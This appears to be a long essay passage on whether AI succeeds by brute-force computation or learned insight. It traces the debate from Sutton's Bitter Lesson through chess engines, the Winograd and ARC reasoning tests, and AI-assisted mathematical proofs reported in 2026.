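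Kasparov thought AlphaZero's style reflected the truth about chess, because no programmer had put their prejudices into it. That seems too strong, since separate training runs produced versions of AlphaZero that favoured different defences to the same opening.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), saw the same history as a series of defeats for human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation are eventually the most effective, "by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and the added knowledge tends to make the system more complicated and less able to use the extra computing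 power. Eventually, a system based on search and learning overtakes it.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says that in Go, years of effort to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse".

The two readings can be reconciled, because AlphaZero could have acquired something like insight through an enormous amount of computation. Sutton counts learning, like search, as a way of using computation, so a program that examines fewer positions can still be an example of his lesson. Kasparov was more interested in what the program had learned than in how much computation it took.

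The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved to designing the network and its chips and preparing the training data. Convolution, for example, builds in the human insight that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a method, including the electricity. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

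DeepMind's experiments support Brooks on the importance of design. Using the same training games, its researchers compared AlphaGo Zero's network with the older kind. A better arrangement of the layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. But neither improvement involved knowledge of good Go moves. AlphaZero even stopped using Go's symmetries and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Sutton also accepts that people should build general methods of discovery, and he mentions convolution without objecting to it. Brooks is therefore convincing about the cost and the human effort, but he doesn't show that programmers need to supply expert knowledge of a game.

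The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen also objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He describes Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, and guesses that it would have easily beaten anything like AlphaZero in 1997. He admits he has no evidence, but a rough calculation supports him. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about a trillion operations a second, so AlphaZero's self-play would have taken it more than a century. Anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov that year was right to build in human knowledge.

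### Do language models fit the lesson?

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton was less sure in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He said language models use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the essay's lesson.

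Dwarkesh Patel suggested that such a system could start from a language model. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge did not have to be bad in principle, but said that it always had been in practice. He speculated that researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach.

Results from Go only partly support Sutton's view. AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and used some handcrafted features, lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. But Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games hadn't kept it from becoming superhuman. A Go program can also learn from a clear win or loss, whereas many uses of language have no such test. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

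### Doing the search in advance

If learning and search are both ways of using computation, more of one should make up for less of the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards of up to 9×9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This held until the search was down to a single position.

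Ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points over the range where training helped. The rating rose smoothly, without the sudden jumps that Jones thought might indicate a key insight. This fits Sutton's reading, but it is only weak evidence against insight, because a rating averages over many kinds of position and could rise smoothly while the network learned one idea after another.

DeepMind tried to make a program play chess without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move. This produced 15 billion evaluations and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the program scores each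 legal move once and plays the best, without looking at any replies.

The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a new one. Against other programs, though, its rating was only 2299. A tournament between programs shows how much search still helped:

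| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million-weight network | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1777 (policy) or 1992 (value) | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (policy) or 2418 (value) | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, a twentieth of a second per legal move | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela, an open-source program built on the same principles, each ran 400 simulations per move when searching. Each program's rating with search was more than 400 points higher than the better of its two ratings without search. DeepMind's network, which was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations, finished about 400 rating points behind Stockfish.

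Human design made a difference here too. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same setup but gave the network partial credit for estimates close to Stockfish's. On a set of chess puzzles, this change closed the gap with AlphaZero's 400-simulation search.

### Engines in 2026

Stockfish's developers combined learned judgement with the old kind of search. In 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and in 2024 they removed the handwritten evaluation. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Ruoss and colleagues explain that the network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb, so it indirectly acquired some human chess knowledge.

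*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the strongest engine, and its developers have since released versions 18 and 19. AlphaZero's creators had said that its results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta was inherently superior in chess. Stockfish's record since then suggests that alpha-beta mainly needed a better evaluation function. Shannon's selective search did return in AlphaZero and Leela, which learned which moves to examine. But Stockfish uses its network to evaluate positions, much as Deep Blue used its features, and decides where to search mostly by other methods.

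Leela's networks have become strong players even without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level using only its policy network. The paper's own match is much weaker evidence of that level, since BT4 won five games against one person rated a little over 2100.

These networks recognise some things that would be hard to find by looking ahead. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out indefinitely because the opponent has no way to break in. A conventional engine may report an advantage for the stronger side however deeply it searches, because nothing decisive ever happens. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only move that reaches a fortress and judging the position a draw. The example was presumably a favourable one, but it shows the sort of understanding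 that critics had said brute force lacked.

### Predicting a person's move

A strong program's intuition can still be very different from a person's. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether weakening an engine makes it play more like a weak player. They limited Stockfish to various search depths and compared its choices with people's moves on Lichess. The strongest version generally predicted moves best, even those of players far below its level. Leela matched people's moves more often than Stockfish did, but about equally often at every level of players' skill.

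Their own program, Maia, uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games instead of self-play. They trained nine versions on games by players at different levels, with ratings from about 1100 to 1900. Maia predicted human moves much better than either engine, and each version was best at predicting the moves of players close to the level it had learned from. *Maia-2* (2024) covered all these levels with a single model, using 169 million games.

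This supports the idea of chess as a laboratory of cognition better than AlphaZero's victories do, because Maia has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good moves. But *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model how people reach their decisions. Like Centaur, Maia predicts people's choices without explaining them.

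Adding a tree search also makes Maia's predictions worse, probably because AlphaZero's search corrects mistakes that people's own search would miss. This result doesn't mean that people choose moves by intuition alone, since experiments on planning have shown that they do look ahead.

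## Are reasoning tests and open problems in mathematics falling the same way?

Language models have beaten tests that researchers built to resist shortcuts, and in 2026 they proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Both achievements took a great deal of computation, as Deep Blue's win did. But a program can use computation either to examine one possibility after another or to learn beforehand which few deserve attention. The recent successes depend much more on learning than Deep Blue did, though many still involve a lot of trial and error.

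### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His first item gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", the answer to the matching question is the suitcase.

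The pairing defeats simple tricks because a program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence right and the other wrong. It scores 50% on average when the examiner picks one of the two at random. Levesque also excluded items that word associations could settle. A sentence about a fast racecar was unsuitable, for example, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Getting both sentences in the pair right seemed to require knowing that a thing won't fit into something smaller than itself.

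Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). In the test's only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 related problems. By November 2019 a language model had scored 90.1% on 273 of the original sentences, on which people score about 95%. A language model can work out what "it" refers to by substituting each noun and comparing the probabilities of the two resulting sentences. The model that scored 90.1% also had extra training on sentences from a collection of about 44,000 similar problems.

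In a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that he was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine would have to do so too. They find this defeat more sobering than the ones at chess and Go, because nearly everyone can understand a pronoun, while most people play those games badly and are no less intelligent for it.

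Hofstadter was right that the test was too narrow, but "brute force" poorly describes how models passed it. A model had only two readings to compare, so there was almost nothing to search, and nearly all of the computation went into learning from text beforehand.

Some of the success came from flaws in the test. Word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, such as one about whether a roof or a tree needs to be "repaired". When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for such flaws, the models' scores dropped significantly. This drop is better evidence that the models lacked understanding than the fact that machines work differently from people, but the models tested date from around 2020. Critics had proposed from the start that programs should also explain their answers, and today's language models can explain why a large trophy won't fit in a suitcase.

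### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to design a test that systems couldn't beat through practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

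His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and the matching output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every square right. For example, each input might contain several shapes, and the output might be the largest one, recoloured red. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

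The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used search. Its programmer wrote 142 operations on grids by hand, such as cutting out a shape or reflecting a picture, and the program searched for a combination that turned every example input into its output. There are about 2.9 million ways to chain three such operations and 400 million ways to chain four. The program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. It had the same weakness as early selective chess programs, because more computing couldn't help if the programmer had left out an operation that the puzzle needed. But the competition's entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, nearly all by some form of brute-force search, so the test was less resistant to search than Chollet had intended.

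In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replaced the hand-written operations with a language model. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, including revisions of the most promising ones. His system ran the programs on the puzzle's examples and kept those that gave the right outputs. It scored 43% on unpublished puzzles.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies abstraction and analogy, compared brute-force solutions to ARC with machine chess. Deep Blue won without the general intelligence that people had thought chess required, and a program could likewise solve Chollet's puzzles without forming the abstractions he wanted to test.

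Her comparison fits the 2020 winner well, but Greenblatt's system is a harder case. About 10^395 strings of 200 characters are possible, so a system that finds a working program among 8,000 attempts is extremely selective. But it still does far more trial and error than a person, who probably considers only a few rules before solving the puzzle. AlphaZero similarly examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue but far more than a grandmaster.

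The next advance came from models that reason at length before answering. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. In 2025 Mitchell and her colleagues asked o3 and other models to state the rules they had found in a simpler set of puzzles. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. Her concern was therefore partly justified even for a model that no longer searched through thousands of programs.

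### Where the ARC tests stand

Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 without the kinds of puzzle that brute-force search had solved. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen's system and three others passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

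| System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 per puzzle |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 per puzzle |
| Chen's system, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra with its own notes, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| GPT-6 Astra with its earlier reasoning kept | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |

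The last two rows differ only in the software around the model and how long it was set to reason. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar gain for an earlier model when its reasoning was kept between moves and long records were condensed. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% when its reasoning was kept and 70.3% on the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. A model whose reasoning is discarded has to work out the same things again, like the chess programs that McCarthy complained kept rejecting the same moves.

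More reasoning also made Astra cheaper to run. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. That rules out random button-pressing but not search. Deep Blue examined billions of positions before making a single move on the board, and the number of actions a model takes likewise doesn't show how many it considered first.

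Other systems search explicitly. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one in which independent agents write and test programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, its agents try a few actions at a time and record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards, and Frieder credits many small design and training choices rather than any single idea. Search without a neural network can still solve some puzzles very cheaply. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle.

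Chollet's definition makes these results hard to interpret, because it takes account of experience as well as success. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text before it attempts its first puzzle, and developers can also train it on artificial puzzles of the same kind. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde tried to limit that experience by training a small network from scratch, mostly on the thousand or so published puzzles. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its 44% may be better evidence of efficient learning than a much higher score from a model trained on most of the internet. But the large models do solve puzzles they have never seen, whereas Deep Blue could not play checkers. The ARC Prize Foundation is now preparing a fourth version of ARC-AGI, about inventing new ideas.

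### Proofs that check every case

Mathematicians used a form of brute force long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, a result known as the four-colour theorem. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and proved that every map must contain at least one. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of the arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no map needs five.

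A more extreme example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The first 7,825 numbers have about 10^2355 colourings, too many for any computer to try. The researchers' program used a SAT solver, which deduces the colours that earlier choices force. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue, and if 12 is blue too, 13 has to be red. Each deduction eliminates an enormous number of colourings at once. The program split the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processors finished in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and nobody learned from it why the limit is 7,825.

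### The proofs of 2026

Enumeration works when people can reduce a problem to a finite list of cases. Most of the famous results of 2026 concern infinitely many cases, and no one had found a way to reduce them to a finite list.

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. It is the conjecture that every one of an infinite set of solutions to an equation closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers lies on one line. *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) notes that computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions and found them all on the line. Such checking could have disproved the hypothesis by finding an exception, but it could never have proved it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean,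 a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

Two other results are similar. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about when shortcuts past brute force exist. The determinant of a 20 × 20 table of numbers is a sum of 2.4 × 10^18 products, some added and some subtracted, yet a standard method finds it in a few thousand steps. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. The new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A proof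 has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. *Quanta*'s December report on the two proofs notes that the related P versus NP problem remains open.

OpenAI's largest release looks more like trial and error. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) adds that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 within a day. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI was searching broadly for problems the model could solve, but a single prompt leaves a person little room to steer the search for any particular proof.

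Alpöge gave months of expert guidance, whereas OpenAI used single prompts, according to a *Quanta* report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

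### Does AI win by trying cases?

The common view that all of this is brute force overlooks that persistence works only if the program's guesses are already very good. Stewartson (2026), for example, writes in *Mathocalypse* that chatbots can "persistently try infinite combinations of existing math constructs" until one works. Real proofs don't divide neatly into steps, and they usually allow more than one route, but suppose roughly that a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. A program that tried all 10^50 combinations at a trillion a second would need about 10^30 years, while one that picked the right step 90% of the time would complete the proof in about one attempt in 200.

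Like the rules of chess, a proof checker such as Lean lets a program find out which attempts have failed without asking an expert, which makes persistence more useful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that a computer checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, but the statement itself can be wrong. A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem might say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3, which is false because a, b and c could all be zero. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. The Riemann proof avoided this problem by proving a statement already in Lean's standard mathematical library.

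AI does not seem to be solving open problems mainly by trying cases. If it were, one would expect it to be unusually good at counterexamples, since a single case can refute a conjecture. That seemed plausible in July 2026. *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026) describes a week in which language models refuted several long-standing conjectures. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examines the 300 open problems that papers mention most often and finds that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade. AI had also helped to settle most of the 32 problems in the top 100 that were resolved in six months, more than mathematicians had settled from 1992 to 2025.

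This is good evidence against the simple version of the brute-force view, though the difference between a fifth and a quarter is small enough to be chance. It is weaker evidence about how the models work, because finding a counterexample can take a subtle construction, and a proof can consist of checking an enormous number of cases, as the proof of the four-colour theorem did. People also gave the models a lot of help on some of the problems.

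Another suspicion is that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it, a reasonable worry about a release that covered one problem in eleven. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, for the case of the Riemann hypothesis. People had been naming that problem as the one to watch for three decades, so nobody can have picked it afterwards for being easy.

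### What is a proof for?

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real work is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

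Thurston had seen what can happen when theorems are proved faster than other people can understand them. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. They thought he would soon leave little to prove, and outsiders found it hard to learn from his papers. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think as he did. No computer was involved, so the danger he described comes from fast, poorly explained proofs, whether people or computers produce them.

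The Riemann proof is an extreme case. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected that extracting the ideas would take years. Alpöge released the code without a paper. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he was joking and that the true figure is about 60,000. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

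That last remark is encouraging. Thompson's endgame table lay outside Michie's human window because it contained only positions and moves. A Lean proof contains definitions and intermediate results, each stated precisely, so people and programs can look for the ones that matter and cut the rest. Some AI proofs don't need this work. Jared Lichtman had spent four years on a conjecture about sets of numbers in which none divides another. He said that GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to a related problem of Paul Erdős's was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. How long a proof is evidently depends on the problem, the machine, and what the proof's makers asked for.

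Mathematicians have also gained some tools. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to translate his own papers into Lean and check them, and says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now do the same. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. A human referee might have taken months to find them, but the same competition had also led Vakil to post the draft a year earlier than planned.

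An AI translation of a proof into Lean can mislead readers. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not follow the written proof. The code can be correct while readers of the paper learn a different or faulty argument. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but fear that doing it as fast as possible would cause lasting damage.

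Other critics care more about the mathematical community than the proofs. Grossman calls OpenAI's release the opposite of how small groups of specialists normally collaborate. Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI to doping in sport. But Gallagher (2026), in *Slow Maths*, also blames mathematicians for turning their subject into a race, with prizes for a few heroes and a rush to publish. On this account, mathematicians had already started to reward results over understanding, much as chess tournaments rewarded playing strength, and AI is now beating them by that measure.

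Go players went through something similar after AlphaGo, but djbinder points out that Go is a contest between people, so professionals can keep playing each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem doesn't need to be proved again once a machine has proved it. Mathematicians could still explain and teach what the machines find, and by Thurston's standard that would be real mathematical work. Hampshire, who had hoped to become a mathematician, doubts that anyone will pay for it, because universities have paid mathematicians to prove theorems.
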